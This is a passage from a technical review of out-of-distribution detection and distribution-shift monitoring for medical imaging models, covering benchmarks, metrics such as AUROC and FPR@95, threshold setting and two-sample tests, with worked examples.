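A detector's test result depends as much on the chosen cases as on the detector. Almost any method can tell a holiday photograph from a chest X-ray, but all of them may miss an unfamiliar lung disease. A published AUROC therefore means little unless the reader knows which cases counted as OOD and whether the developers tuned the detector on similar ones.

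### Choosing the cases

Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, sorted unsuitable inputs into three groups: incorrectly prepared images, images with a disease or artefact absent from the training data, and images unrelated to the task. They tested detectors on chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and tissue slides. Some methods did well on some groups but failed to recognise images close to the training data as unsuitable.

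Some tests still leave out such images. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) tests a detector on 50 MRI images and a mix of 50 photographs, X-rays and non-medical images. The detector classified 99 of the 100 images correctly and wrongly flagged one MRI image. The paper calls this test preliminary and lists damaged MRI slices and other types of scan as future work. The sample is also too small to estimate the false alarm rate precisely, since one false alarm in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

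The Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge was an early attempt at a common test. Its ID data were brain MRI scans of healthy adults and CT scans of patients over 50 referred for colonoscopy. Most of the OOD scans contained artificial changes, and some showed real diseases. According to Gutbrod and colleagues, results varied greatly between types of anomaly, and no method was robust enough for clinical use. Success in the challenge did not carry over to other tests. In *Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images*, a re-creation of the winning entry from 2022 reached an AUROC of only 56% on CT scans with more realistic changes.

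Real OOD cases usually come from another collection, so a detector may recognise its equipment or processing instead of the disease. Some newer tests try to control for this:

- Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, alter the test recordings themselves, for example by swapping electrode channels or filtering out high frequencies. Each OOD recording has an unaltered twin, so only the alteration can explain a difference in score.
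- *CURE-OOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict survival from head and neck CT scans, separates ID from OOD scans by acquisition settings such as exposure time and X-ray tube current.
- *CLASP* (2026), which presents a detector built on vision-language models, uses a chest X-ray test whose designers removed images that occur in both the ID and the OOD collection. Otherwise the same X-ray could have counted as both.

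Artificial alterations allow this control but are less realistic. A real switch of EEG equipment may change the amplifier, the electrodes and the patients at the same time.

### FPR@95 and the positive class

Besides the AUROC, most studies report FPR@95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. Its meaning depends on which class the researchers call positive:

| Positive class | Where the threshold lies | What FPR@95 measures |
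|---|---|---|
| OOD | The detector flags 95% of OOD cases | Share of ID cases flagged (false alarms) |
| ID | The detector accepts 95% of ID cases | Share of OOD cases accepted (misses) |

The two values can differ widely for the same detector. Suppose 20 ID images have OOD scores of 1, 2, 3, ..., 20. Of 20 OOD images, 18 score 30 and two score 5.5. If the detector must flag 19 of the 20 OOD images, the threshold has to drop to 5.5. It then also flags 15 ID images, so FPR@95 is 75%. If the detector must instead accept 19 of the 20 ID images, a threshold of 20 is enough. It then misses only the two low-scoring OOD images, so FPR@95 is 10%. The AUROC is 92.5% in both cases.

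*CLASP* defines OOD as the positive class. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) write in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* that a threshold that keeps 95% of ID cases has a true positive rate of 95%, which makes ID the positive class. Gutbrod and colleagues mix the two conventions. They define OOD as positive but say they measure the false positive rate when the detector classifies 95% of the ID data correctly, and under that definition the rate would always be 5%. In their supplement, the values for the tissue and surgery images are multiples of 1/251 and 1/427. The ID test sets contain 251 and 427 images, so the values are shares of ID images flagged.

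Another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on the proportion of cases that are OOD, because precision is the share of flags that are correct. In the tissue test of Gutbrod and colleagues, the average OOD set is 24 times as large as the ID set. Softmax confidence scored 94% on this measure for near-OOD images, although its AUROC was 56%. Random flagging would have scored about as well, because over 90% of the images were OOD. Gutbrod and colleagues therefore also calculate the measure with ID as the positive class and report the harmonic mean of the two values, which is low if either value is low.

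### OpenMIBOOD: 24 methods on three tasks

*OpenMIBOOD* is the broadest of these comparisons for medical image classifiers. Gutbrod and colleagues combined 14 datasets into three benchmarks and trained one classifier for each. They then tested 24 detection methods, all of which work with the trained classifier without changing its parameters.

| | Tissue | Surgery | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's task | Dividing cell, look-alike or neither | Which of six instruments is visible, if any | Alzheimer's disease or healthy |
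| Covariate-shifted ID | Two other scanners | Medium or heavy smoke | Another type of MRI scan; a scanner left out of training |
| Near-OOD | Other tumours, from people and dogs | Other instruments, in gallbladder, bowel and robotic surgery | Strokes, large tumours, CT scans |
| Far-OOD | Cervical cells, breast needle samples | Bowel polyps, eye surgery | Heart, abdomen |

The runner-up, ViM, adds the classifier's output to the residual score. Wang and colleagues multiply the residual score (the length of the feature vector's part outside the principal space) by a constant α and treat the product as the logit of an extra, "virtual" class:

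$$f_0 = \alpha\,\lVert R^T(z-o)\rVert, \qquad S(x) = \frac{e^{f_0}}{e^{f_0} + \sum_k e^{f_k}}$$

Here $f_k$ are the logits of the real classes. The constant α scales the virtual logit so that its average over the training data matches that of the largest real logit. For real logits of 3 and 0, a virtual logit of 1 gives a score of 0.11 and a virtual logit of 5 gives 0.88. A case gets a high score if its features lie far from the principal space or if all its real logits are small. Ranking cases by this score gives the same order as ranking them by the virtual logit plus the energy score.

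The table gives near-OOD results for eight of the methods. The first four numeric columns are AUROCs in per cent, and the last column is the average share of ID images flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD images.

| Method | Tissue | Surgery | Brain MRI | Average | ID images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, weighted layers (MDSEns) | 91.8 | 97.1 | 99.5 | 96.1 | 12 |
| ViM | 62.7 | 81.1 | 98.4 | 80.7 | 49 |
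| Residual score | 65.8 | 77.0 | 96.7 | 79.8 | 50 |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 63.2 | 76.5 | 96.2 | 78.6 | 51 |
| Nearest neighbours | 61.6 | 55.4 | 97.7 | 71.6 | 63 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 52.2 | 67.7 | 71.7 | 63.9 | 80 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 55.9 | 50.2 | 53.5 | 53.2 | 92 |
| Energy | 56.9 | 40.2 | 49.4 | 48.8 | 92 |

The averages combine very different tasks. On brain MRI, the top five methods in the table separated nearly all near-OOD scans, while on tissue, every method except the top one scored below 66%. Part of the success on MRI may come from differences between collections. The scans with large tumours, for example, came from another project that had already processed them. Gutbrod and colleagues reduced such differences for the stroke scans by applying their own processing and excluding poor-quality scans.

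Far-OOD images were not always easier to detect than near-OOD ones. In the surgery benchmark, ViM's AUROC fell from 81% on near-OOD images to 55% on far-OOD images. All but ten of the 1,000 polyp images show no instrument, and the classifier returned "no instrument" for them with more confidence than for ID images. That answer is correct, and its high confidence gave confidence-based detectors no basis for flagging the images, even though they show another organ.

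The ID test set for surgery also comes from a single operation, and the training set comes from four others. The 427 test frames may therefore look unusual compared with the training data, which could help explain why many methods scored well below 50% on this task. Adding a second operation to the test set might change the ranking of methods considerably.

Gutbrod and colleagues found that feature-based methods did better on medical images, while methods based on the classifier's output did better on ordinary photographs. They suggest that medical images form more compact groups in feature space because they vary less and belong to fewer classes. The standard deviation of pixel intensity was about 0.15 in the tissue and surgery images, compared with 0.23 in ImageNet. Their explanation is untested, but it is a reason not to choose a medical detector by its rank on photographs.

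### What the top-ranked method detects

MDSEns calculates a Mahalanobis distance at every layer of the network and combines the distances in a weighted sum. Logistic regression fits the weights to examples of ID and OOD images. In *OpenMIBOOD*, the OOD examples came from the same near-OOD datasets as the test images, though from other slides, operations or scans. Other methods also used these examples to choose settings, but MDSEns could learn from them which layers reveal the particular changes in those datasets. Gutbrod and colleagues mark its results as potentially misleading.

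They also found that MDSEns mostly responds to differences in scanner and stain. The tissue data show this well, because some sets differ from the ID images in only one respect:

| Tissue set | Difference from the ID images | AUROC (%) | ID images flagged to catch 95% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain 1b | Scanner | 98.6 | 4 |
| Domain 1c | Scanner | 99.8 | 1 |
| Domain 5 | Tumour type | 71.5 | 84 |
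| Domain 7 | Tumour type | 73.8 | 87 |
| Domain 6a | Tumour type, species, scanner and laboratory | 99.0 | 2 |

Domains 5 and 7 share a laboratory, scanner and staining protocol with the ID images. A pathology department trying to detect an unfamiliar tumour on its own scanner can therefore expect an AUROC near 72%, rather than the 92% average for all seven near-OOD tumour sets. The early layers that MDSEns includes respond to colour and edges, which a new stain or scanner changes throughout the image.

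Surgical smoke shows the opposite weakness. MDSEns reached an AUROC of 84% on frames with heavy smoke but only 46% with medium smoke. Medium smoke often drifts through parts of the frame without an instrument, and the classifier relies mainly on the instrument, so its features barely encode the smoke. The benchmark defines medium smoke as leaving an instrument clearly recognisable and heavy smoke as obscuring it, so the detector missed the frames in which smoke probably mattered less. A classifier of organs might encode the same smoke much more strongly.

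Gutbrod and colleagues' text and table are inconsistent about whether ViM or the residual score did better on medium smoke, so this result does not support choosing one over the other. They write that ViM did worse because the energy score failed there, with an AUROC of 24%, but their table lists AUROCs of 64% for ViM and 39% for the residual score.

Output confidence failed for a different reason, as the surgery classifier was more confident about some unfamiliar instruments than about familiar ones. When it labelled an instrument a "Grasper" (a gripping tool), its average confidence was 79% on ID frames and 94% on frames from robotic surgery in pigs, which showed instruments it had never seen. The features of these frames lay close to those of real graspers, and the classifier seems to use this label for instruments that fit no other class. The methods based on its output averaged an AUROC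 of 34% on the robotic frames, which means they usually rated these frames as more normal than ID frames.

### Results without OOD examples for tuning

To examine how much MDSEns depends on its tuning examples, Krumpl and colleagues fitted its layer weights with one OOD dataset at a time and tested the result on all the others. Early layers received the most weight for some changes in tissue images, middle layers for some changes in surgery, and late layers for ImageNet photographs. Even two near-OOD sets for the same photographs led to different weights. MDSEns averaged an AUROC of 98% on the medical benchmarks but 54% on ImageNet.

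Their own method, PRISM, uses several layers but only ID data:

1. Average the feature maps of each selected layer and scale the resulting vector to length 1.
2. Join the vectors into one and find its 512 principal directions in the training data.
3. Compute the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class within these directions, and the squared length of the residual outside them.
4. Multiply the two values to get the OOD score.

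On the medical benchmarks, PRISM reached an average AUROC of 94.9%, compared with 84.1% for a normalised Mahalanobis distance at the last hidden layer. The residual alone did slightly better than the product, with 95.7%. These averages cannot be compared with the near-OOD averages above, because Krumpl and colleagues also included far-OOD images and an added group of even more distant ones. Sensitivity to scanners and stains also raises an average over such a mixture, so the result does not show whether PRISM would recognise the tumours of domain 5.

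Another way to avoid needing OOD examples is to replace the classifier's features with those of a general encoder. Di Salvo and colleagues did this on the tissue splits of *OpenMIBOOD*, which raised the near-OOD AUROC of the residual score from 66% to 83% and that of nearest neighbours from 62% to 80%. The choice of encoder made a much larger difference than the choice between these two scores. ViM, which combines the residual score with the logits of a small classification layer, fell to 47%. Softmax confidence from such a layer was no better than chance on these images.

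### Unusual cases and wrong answers

OOD detection identifies cases that differ from the development data, while failure detection identifies cases the model gets wrong. Testing a detector on one task does not show how well it performs the other. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) reports that segmentation models outlined some shifted scans well but failed on several in-distribution scans, especially those of kidney tumours and COVID-19.

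Suppose a classifier diagnoses 85 of 100 images from a new scanner correctly. A perfect OOD detector flags all 100 images, but only 15 of them are misdiagnosed. Suppose a confidence score flags the 30 images with the least certain diagnoses, and 10 of those are misdiagnosed. The score is a poor OOD detector, but it finds errors more efficiently.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) tested methods on photographs and tissue slides, scoring each by how well it found wrong answers. The ranking changed with the kind of test image. OOD methods such as the Mahalanobis distance did best when the images had nothing to do with the classifier's task. Their lead largely disappeared when the images showed new but related classes. On covariate-shifted images, simple softmax scores clearly outperformed them.

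*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, using only ID cases. None of the advanced methods, including those that other researchers had recommended for OOD detection, consistently found more wrong diagnoses than softmax confidence. This agrees with Anthony and Kamnitsas's skin and ultrasound results, where confidence scores were better than distance scores at finding errors but worse at finding artefacts.

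Bomatter and Gouk tested how well different scores detect altered electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity, and how well they predict a classifier's accuracy. One classifier separated normal from abnormal recordings, using data from over 2,300 people, and another separated healthy people from patients with mild cognitive impairment or dementia, using data from 1,122. Scores based on the classifiers' outputs largely failed to detect altered recordings. Scores from a generative model did considerably better, especially when the alterations were more severe. Both kinds of score predicted the classifiers' accuracy. Bomatter and Gouk conclude that output scores reflect the classifier's uncertainty about hard cases, while generative scores reflect unfamiliar data, and that a monitor can combine them.

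Generative scores succeeded on EEG recordings but have failed on photographs. Two of the scores that Bomatter and Gouk tested flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. The two-second, 19-channel EEG recordings are also much smaller than most medical images, so these results may not carry over to imaging.

### Finding bad segmentations within a hospital

When researchers test failure detection on scans from several hospitals, they often rank all the scans together. Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, show that this can make a weak detector look good. They trained a model to outline the prostate on MRI scans from one hospital and tested it on 86 scans from five others. The average Dice score per hospital ranged from 18% to 89%. A detector that only recognised the hospital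 could therefore rank most bad outlines above most good ones without identifying which scans within a hospital needed correction.

They measured performance by excess risk. They sorted the scans from least to most suspicious and calculated the mean error (1 minus the Dice score) of the first scan, the first two, and so on. Excess risk is the average of these means minus the average for a perfect order, which ranks the scans from lowest to highest error. A perfect detector therefore scores 0. For three scans with errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the perfect order gives means of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.3, which average 0.183. A detector that swaps the last two scans gives means of 0.1, 0.35 and 0.3, which average 0.25, so its excess risk is 0.067.

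The table gives the excess for the prostate scans, multiplied by 100, so lower values are better.

| Score | All hospitals together | Average within hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, shape of the outline | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Agreement with outlines on aligned reference scans | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance, encoder features around the outline | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Euclidean distance, hand-designed features of the whole image | 5.5 | 7.5 |
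| Mahalanobis distance, encoder features of the whole image | 6.6 | 7.3 |

When all the prostate scans are ranked together, outline shape appears to be a much better signal than encoder features around the outline. When scans are ranked within each hospital, the two are practically equal. When Joham and colleagues outlined the hippocampus, a part of the brain, the encoder features did better across all scans, but the two scores were again statistically indistinguishable within hospitals. Whole-image features did badly on the prostate in both rankings because they mainly capture how a hospital's scans look and contain little information about the outline.

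Each hospital supplied only 12 to 30 prostate scans, so the results within hospitals are imprecise. The 95% interval for the shape score, for example, runs from 1.3 to 4.3. Joham and colleagues recommend reporting both rankings. A company that reviews scans from many hospitals can use the information about which hospital has the most failures, while a radiologist at one hospital needs the ranking within it. The same caution applies to Woodland and colleagues' liver models, because a distance can separate good outlines from bad ones partly by separating scans according to their source.

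### How many flags are correct

A hospital needs to know what share of flagged cases are really OOD. This depends on the detector's sensitivity (the share of OOD cases it flags), its specificity (the share of ID cases it accepts) and the share π of OOD cases among all cases:

$$P(\text{OOD} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-\pi)}$$

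Suppose a detector has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and 1% of 10,000 cases are OOD. It flags 95 of the 100 OOD cases, but also 495 of the 9,900 in-distribution cases. Only 95 of its 590 flags, or 16%, are correct.

| Share of OOD cases | Specificity 95% | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 49% |
| 1% | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 10% | 68% | 91% | 99% |

In the tissue benchmark, OOD images outnumber ID images by 24 to 1. At that ratio and 95% specificity, 99.8% of the same detector's flags would be correct. Gutbrod and colleagues note that clinics instead see mostly ID cases.

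Their near-OOD results look much less useful when the share of OOD cases is realistic. At the threshold that catches 95% of OOD images, MDSEns flagged on average 12% of ID images and ViM 49%. If 1% of cases were OOD, about 7% of MDSEns's flags and 2% of ViM's would be correct. Staff will probably stop looking closely at flagged images if 49 of every 50 are false alarms, as they would be with ViM.

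A higher threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. The increase may be small for gross errors, such as a knee X-ray, because these cases often score far above any ordinary image. For near-OOD cases whose scores overlap with those of ordinary images, no threshold gives both few misses and few false alarms.

### Setting and checking a threshold locally

A hospital that sets its threshold at a percentile of in-distribution scores can choose the percentile by how many false alarms its staff can handle. If a department takes 200 chest X-rays a day and can check four false alarms, the false-alarm rate should be 2%.

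1. Collect consecutive local X-rays that played no part in building the reference set, and have someone confirm that they are suitable for the model. Use one image per patient, because repeated images of the same person add little information.
2. Compute their OOD scores and sort them from lowest to highest. With n scores and a target rate of a, choose the score at position (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up. For 999 X-rays and a rate of 2%, this is the 980th score.
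3. Flag every new X-ray with a higher score.
4. Count the flags in a fresh set of ordinary X-rays before showing any to staff.

If new X-rays come from the same distribution as the collected ones, the expected false alarm rate is 2%. The actual rate depends on which X-rays the hospital collected. With 999 X-rays, it will usually lie between 1.2% and 3%. With 99, it could be anywhere from 0.2% to 5.5%, or from one false alarm every two or three days to eleven a day. With a threshold supplied by the manufacturer, the expected rate may not be 2%, because ordinary local images may score higher than the manufacturer's images.

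The overall false-alarm rate can also hide a high rate in one group. Suppose 5% of the X-rays come from portable machines, which are used for bedridden patients, and the detector wrongly flags 21% of these but only 1% of the rest. The overall rate is 2%, as planned, yet over half the false alarms are for bedridden patients. The hospital can find such differences by counting flags separately by machine, age group and ward. It can then add portable images to the reference set or set a separate threshold for them.

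These steps control false alarms but do not measure misses. Reviewing a random sample of accepted cases hardly helps. In the example with 10,000 cases, only five of the 9,410 accepted ones are OOD, so staff would have to check about 1,900 images to find one. A more practical test uses images known to be unsuitable, such as knees, side views, children's X-rays and failed exposures. Even if the detector flags all 50 images in such a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 6%. The result applies only to the kinds of images tested, and the hospital should not use the same images to adjust the threshold.

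If labelled local cases show that using confidence reveals errors missed when using distance alone, the monitor can use both scores with a stricter threshold for each. If each score has a false alarm rate of 1%, the combined rate is at most 2%, however the two scores are related.

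## Testing whether a batch of cases comes from a changed distribution

Like the pneumonia outbreak, a change in the mix of scanners can affect a model even when no single case looks unusual. Suppose 16% of a hospital's chest X-rays come from scanner B and the rest from scanner A, and then B's share doubles to 32%. The reference set contains plenty of images from B, so none of the new images is unusual. But if the classifier is 92% accurate on images from A and 80% accurate on images from B, overall accuracy falls from 90% to 88%.

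Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, call a change in the mix of patients a subgroup shift. They trained a model to grade diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. It found between 50% and 79% of the cases that needed referral, depending on the patients' ethnicity, so its overall performance could change with the mix. A hospital can track the mix directly only if it records the relevant attribute.

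A two-sample test compares a batch of new cases with reference cases. The null hypothesis is that both come from the same distribution. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true, and the monitor reports a shift if the p-value is below the significance level, usually 5%. The test's power, or detection rate, is the probability that it reports a real shift. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) warn in *Failing Loudly* that kernel tests lose power in high dimensions, so monitors usually apply them to latent features or model outputs instead of pixels.

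### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) checks whether cases resemble others in their own set more than they resemble cases in the other set. A kernel k measures the similarity of two feature vectors. A common choice is

$$k(z,z') = e^{-\lVert z-z'\rVert^2/\sigma}$$

which is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. Rabanser and colleagues set σ to the median distance between all cases in the two sets. With m reference cases $z_i$ and n new cases $z'_i$, the estimate of the squared discrepancy is

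$$\widehat{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} k(z_i,z_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} k(z'_i,z'_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(z_i,z'_j)$$

The first two terms are the average similarities within each set, and the third is twice the average similarity between the sets. Suppose σ is 2 and a single feature has the values 0 and 1 in two reference cases and 2 and 3 in two new cases. The similarity within each set is 0.61 and the average similarity between the sets is 0.22, so the estimate is 0.61 + 0.61 − 0.44 ≈ 0.77.

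A permutation test shows whether such a value could be due to chance:

1. Pool the reference cases and the new cases.
2. Shuffle them, split them into two sets of the original sizes and compute the MMD again.
3. Repeat step 2 many times, for example 999 times.
4. Count the shuffles that give a value at least as large as the original one, add 1, and divide by 1,000 to get the p-value.

If 19 shuffles reach the original value, the p-value is 0.02. The four cases in the example can form only three different pairs of sets, with values of 0.77, −0.12 and −0.65. Even though the original value is the largest, the p-value is 1/3, so four cases are too few for any difference to be significant.

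The shuffling has to keep related images together. Images from one patient resemble each other, so splitting them between the shuffled sets makes those sets more alike than two sets of different patients would be. Shuffling single images would have caused too many false alarms, so Roschewitz and colleagues shuffled whole mammography examinations of four images each.

With enough cases, an MMD test can distinguish any two distributions if its kernel is "characteristic", as the one above is. However, *Compress Then Test* (2023), which proposes a faster version of the test, notes that the computation grows with the square of the sample size. Ten times as many images require about 100 times as many comparisons.

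### Training a classifier to tell new cases from old

Another test trains a second classifier, often called a domain classifier, to guess which set a case came from. If the distributions are identical, it can do no better than chance. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe five steps:

1. Take equal numbers of reference and new cases, and label them 0 and 1.
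2. Shuffle them and divide them into a training part and a held-out part.
3. Train the classifier on the training part.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out part.
5. Compare this accuracy with the 50% expected by chance.

With n held-out cases, the accuracy under the null hypothesis approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). An observed accuracy a therefore lies

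$$z = 2\sqrt{n}\,(a - 0.5)$$

standard deviations above chance. An accuracy of 58% can be weak or strong evidence, depending on n:

| Held-out cases | z | p-value | Power if the true accuracy is 58% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 | 0.055 | 48% |
| 400 | 3.2 | 0.0007 | 94% |

The doubling of scanner B's share from 16% to 32% produces exactly this accuracy. Even a network that recognises the scanner perfectly can only label images from B "new" and images from A "reference". It is right for 32% of the new images and 84% of the reference images, or 58% on average. A substantial change in the mix of patients can thus leave the domain classifier's accuracy not far above chance.

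Cases used to train the classifier cannot also be used to test it. A flexible classifier can find subtler differences but needs more training data, which leaves fewer cases for the test. Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that the classifier's accuracy is easier to interpret than an MMD value. Staff can also look at the images classified as new with the most confidence, which may reveal what changed. Both sets must be processed the same way first, since the classifier could otherwise tell them apart by a difference in file compression.

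### Testing each feature or output separately

A monitor can also apply the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to each feature separately, but then has to correct for the number of tests. If nothing has changed and it runs 32 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³² ≈ 81%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests K:

$$\text{report a shift if}\quad \min_i p_i \le \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

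With 32 features and α = 0.05, the test reports a shift only if the smallest p-value is at most 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. This keeps the overall false alarm rate to at most 5% even if the features are correlated, but it reduces power. With 500 cases in each set, the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution curves must reach about 0.12 for at least one feature, compared with 0.086 for a single test.

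Testing the deployed model's outputs instead keeps K small. This method, black box shift detection, runs one test per class on the predicted probabilities and needs no extra network or training on new cases.

Rabanser and colleagues compared the three approaches on small pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects. They added noise, rotated images, removed examples of one class, and made other changes. The table gives the percentage of shifts each approach detected, averaged over all these changes.

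| Test | 10 new images | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on model outputs | 19 | 47 | 65 | 70 |
| MMD on autoencoder features | 20 | 43 | 53 | 61 |
| Domain classifier | 1 | 21 | 42 | 51 |

The separate tests did well despite the strict correction. The domain classifier did worst, partly because it needed half of the new images for training. All three methods did poorly when few images changed. With 100 images, the output test detected 64% of shifts that affected every image but only 25% of those that affected a tenth of the images. A detector that checks each case individually may be more useful when few images change.

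*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of monitoring in online retail, reproduced the earlier MMD result for 1,000 images to within one percentage point. That result is an average, and the detection rates behind it differ widely. When examples of some classes were missing, MMD detected 60% of the shifts in the digits but only 27% of those in the pictures of objects. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on pixels or random combinations of pixels detected at most 27% and 13%.

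### Retinal images in a simulated postmarket setting

Koch and colleagues compared the same three approaches on 130,486 retinal images from 31,805 patients in California. They imagined a manufacturer checking, after approval, whether incoming images still match those used for validation. In each simulation, the reference set contained the full range of patients and the new set contained only one subgroup. Their version of MMD, the deep-kernel test, trains a neural network to compute the similarities.

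The table gives detection rates in per cent after training on 1,000 images, for different numbers of test images.

| New set contains only | Classifier, 50 images | Classifier, 100 | Classifier, 500 | Deep kernel, 50 images | Deep kernel, 100 | Deep kernel, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other diseases present | 97 | 100 | 100 | 26 | 40 | 100 |
| One ethnic group | 72 | 84 | 93 | 34 | 35 | 100 |
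| Images of merely adequate quality | 47 | 81 | 100 | 12 | 15 | 42 |
| Women | 4 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 12 | 18 |

The domain classifier usually performed best, although the deep kernel was better at detecting the ethnicity shift with 500 images. Human experts cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal image. The classifier detected the shift to an all-female set only 4% to 8% of the time, close to the 5% expected from false alarms alone. After training on 30,000 images, it detected this shift 79% of the time.

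The output test and the classifier both detected a shift to patients with other diseases every time with 100 test images. The output test was weaker than the classifier on most other shifts. It missed a shift to Latin American patients, who already made up most of the reference set, while the classifier detected this shift almost every time after training on 2,000 images. A shift to images too poor to interpret, which the reference set did not contain, was far easier to detect. Both tests detected it every time with only about 50 test images.

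These results reverse the ranking in *Failing Loudly*, but the two studies counted images differently. Koch and colleagues' classifier had 1,000 training images from each set in addition to the test images, whereas Rabanser and colleagues had to take training and test images from the same small sample. The results also depended on the quality of the classifier. With 500 test images, replacing the large network with a shallow one reduced the detection rate for the shift in image quality from 100% to 18%. The deep kernel did worse partly because it worked with much smaller images. At the same low resolution and with 100 test images, the classifier still detected 45% of the quality shifts, against 15% for the deep kernel.

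Detection rates in a hospital will probably be lower for ordinary changes than for a complete switch to one subgroup, which is much more extreme than a doubling of that subgroup's share. Detection rates fell when Koch and colleagues made low-quality images only somewhat more common. A clinic that photographs 50 eyes a day would also need 30 days to collect 1,000 training and 500 test images.

### Features and outputs detect different shifts

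Roschewitz and colleagues avoided domain classifiers because a new one must be trained for each batch. They compared output tests with MMD on features from several encoders, using chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal images. Output tests were clearly better at detecting changes in prevalence, while MMD was better at detecting changes in scanners or patients. With 250 mammography examinations, for example, the output test detected 25% of scanner shifts, and MMD detected at least 80% with every encoder except one with random weights.

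The choice of encoder strongly affected the results. On chest X-rays, tests using features from self-supervised encoders detected changes in the proportion of women 85% of the time with 250 images and every time with 1,000. The output test detected fewer than 5% of these changes. The deployed classifier's features also performed worse than the self-supervised ones. MMD's poor results on retinal images may therefore be due as much to the features as to the test.

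Testing both the outputs and the features covers more kinds of shift than either test alone. With C classes, the outputs give C p-values and the features give one, so the Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by C + 1. With 1,000 images, the combined test detected nearly every kind of shift more than 80% of the time.

### Identifying the kind of shift

The same two tests can help identify what changed. Roschewitz and colleagues distinguish a change in prevalence, a covariate shift (such as a new scanner) and a mixture of the two, without labels for the new cases:

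1. Run the output and feature tests. If neither is significant after correction, stop.
2. Estimate the new prevalence from the model's outputs.
3. Resample the reference set so that its prevalence matches the estimate.
4. Repeat the feature test. If the difference is no longer significant, conclude that only prevalence changed.
5. If the features still differ, repeat the output test. If the outputs differed before the resampling but no longer do, conclude that both prevalence and appearance changed. Otherwise, conclude that only appearance changed.

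Step 2 looks for one weight $w_j$ per class, the ratio of its new prevalence to its reference prevalence. With $\hat p(i \mid x)$ as the model's probability of class i for image x, and m new images, the weights should satisfy as closely as possible

$$P_{ref}(Y=i) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_x \frac{\hat p(i \mid x)}{\sum_j w_j\,\hat p(j \mid x)}$$

Suppose the prevalence of pneumonia was 10% and a perfect model now returns a probability of 1 for 20% of patients and 0 for the rest. A weight of 2 for pneumonia solves the equation, because 0.20/2 = 0.10, and the estimated new prevalence is 2 × 10% = 20%. (The paper defines the ratio the other way round but then uses it as described here.)

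Roschewitz and colleagues simulated each shift 200 times. The method correctly identified changes in prevalence in 85% of simulations with 500 images and 95% with 1,000. It identified scanner shifts in 89% of simulations with 500 images, or 250 mammography examinations. Mixtures of shifts were harder to identify. With 1,000 images, the method identified them in 85% of simulations on average, but in 75% to 79% for some datasets.

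Step 4 treats a non-significant result as evidence that appearance did not change. In a small batch, the feature test may lack the power to detect a new scanner, and the method will then attribute the shift to prevalence alone. The estimate in step 2 can also be wrong when a new scanner raises the predicted probability of pneumonia in healthy patients.

Despite these good results, unlabelled data alone cannot in general separate label shift from covariate shift. The method can identify a change in appearance only if no mixture of ill and healthy reference cases reproduces it. If a covariate shift brings in more images that resemble pneumonia, the method may classify it as a change in prevalence. It also cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new patient group, and Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding metadata to do so. Its three categories do not include changes in outcomes that leave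 the images unchanged, such as those caused by a new drug.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) examined a real shift, the arrival of COVID-19, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group between 2016 and 2020 and a classifier for 14 findings. During this shift, a previously uncommon pattern of lung changes became frequent, and fewer patients came for other reasons.

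One study compared samples of 500 images from two 30-day periods with a 30-day gap between them, then moved both periods forward and repeated the comparison. For each image, it joined an autoencoder's 512 features to the classifier's 14 outputs, and it compared the two samples with an MMD test. The test detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. The classifier's average AUROC for the 14 findings hardly changed over the same period, so stable performance does not show that the data are stable.

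The comparison does not establish how many false alarms the test would raise. Kore and colleagues did not correct their p-values for multiple comparisons, and repeated testing over time needs its own procedure, such as a control chart. Because the reference period moves, the test also stops detecting a difference from the development data once COVID-19 is common in both periods.

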